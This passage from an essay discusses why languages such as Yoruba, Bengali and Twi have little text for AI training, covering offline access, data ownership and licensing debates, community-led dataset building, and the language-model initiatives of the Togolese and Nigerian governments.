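The problem also exists outside Africa, but it is usually less severe there. Official use and schooling in Bengali have evidently not been enough to close the gap with English, though they may partly explain why Bengali has so much more text than Yoruba. Bhojpuri supports this explanation, since it has about as many speakers as Yoruba but even less text, and children who speak it mostly learn to read in Hindi. The amount of text seems to depend on whether people learn to write a language and use it in public life. Africa stands out because so many of its large languages lack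 this schooling and public use.

More text alone won't give Bengali speakers equal service either, because many of them are offline. Only 36.5% of people in rural Bangladesh use the internet, compared with 71.4% in the cities, and 9.2% of households own a computer. A special tax on mobile data rose from 3% in the 2016 financial year to 23% in 2024. Roy and Roy say that internet access isn't the main reason for the shortage of Bengali text, but they don't test this, and people who are offline can't publish web pages. They propose smaller models that run without a connection, for instance on school computers. For village students without internet access, such models could matter more than adding another billion tokens of Bengali to the training data of an online model.

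### Whether to collect more, and who should own it

Most of the proposals so far assume that collecting more text is good for the people who speak the language. Steven Bird, a linguist and computer scientist who works with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, disputes this. In a 2020 paper on decolonising language technology, he argued that Indigenous people have good reason to object when outsiders treat their languages as data free to take. In his view, this turns local knowledge into a commodity and bypasses the people with authority over it, which can repeat the treatment that endangered the languages. He has also argued against seeing small local languages as unfinished versions of English. People may use them at home and in ceremonies and use a larger language to deal with the state, so they may not want a chatbot in their own language.

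This criticism is strongest for a small community whose language is mainly spoken and whose stories may not be meant for everyone. It is weaker for Hausa or Yoruba, which have newspapers, novels, broadcasters and tens of millions of speakers with differing views. No elder or committee can consent on behalf of 94 million people. Even so, someone who records an hour of speech for a few dollars can fairly ask why a foreign company should profit from it without paying.

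Two African licences try to share the benefits of language data more fairly without closing the data off. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which lawyers at the University of Pretoria helped to draft, gives users in African and other developing countries something close to an ordinary open licence. Users elsewhere have to give something back to the community that supplied the data. The Esethu Framework, published in 2025 with a dataset of Xhosa speech, has its own licence, which aims to put income from commercial use towards collecting more data.

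The case for fully open data is mainly practical. The *AfriqueLLM* models and the Pretoria lab's collection exist because researchers could combine text from many sources without negotiating over each one. If every source had its own terms, a university with no legal department might give up. A large company that had to pay for 10 million tokens of Twi might leave the language out, and Twi speakers would end up with a worse model and no income. Licences are also hard to enforce, because nobody outside a company can easily tell what its models were trained on.

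Open release has mostly helped those who already have the computers to use the data. It also leaves a community unable to bargain later, because no one can take back text that thousands of people have downloaded. The sensible rule probably depends on the material. Public news articles and government documents could be open with little harm to anyone. Recordings that a community makes especially for AI are different, because the people who made them can still set terms.

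Who does the work matters as well as who owns the result. Adelani built his datasets for 21 African languages with Masakhane, a network of researchers across the continent, and native speakers helped to translate, label and check the text. Nicholas and Bhatia want funders to support research communities for particular languages, with local speakers involved at every step. This partly answers Bird, because the speakers help to decide what to build. It should also produce better data, given how much bad text has got past people who couldn't read it. Roy and Roy add that universities should treat building a dataset as research, since few academics will do years of work that doesn't count towards their careers.

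### What African governments are doing

The missing languages have become a major concern for African policymakers and technology leaders, according to *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa* (Adegoke, 2026). *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) reports that Togo has asked its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations for models in the country's languages. It quotes a forum on AI in developing countries that calls the plan a way to assert "cultural sovereignty" as well as economic relevance. In September 2025, Nigeria's government released N-ATLAS, an open model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English.

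The two governments are also following different standards of fairness, whether or not they intend to. Nigeria began with its three largest languages, which fits a standard based on numbers of speakers. Togo's call covers the linguistic diversity of the whole country, which is closer to counting every language. The choice of standard also affects how bad the situation looks. Barker reports that 98% of African languages are unsupported, based on a study of six large language models. The continent has around 2,000 languages, so about 40 have support. These probably include most of the largest ones, so the share of Africans without support in any language they speak must be far below 98%.

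Governments differ on ownership too. Anyone can download an open model like N-ATLAS, including foreign companies that would have to give something in return under licences like Nwulite Obodo. Nigeria may be right to accept this, since Yoruba speakers gain if those companies' models improve. Togo will face the same decision once its citizens have sent in their recordings, and it would do better to settle the terms before then.
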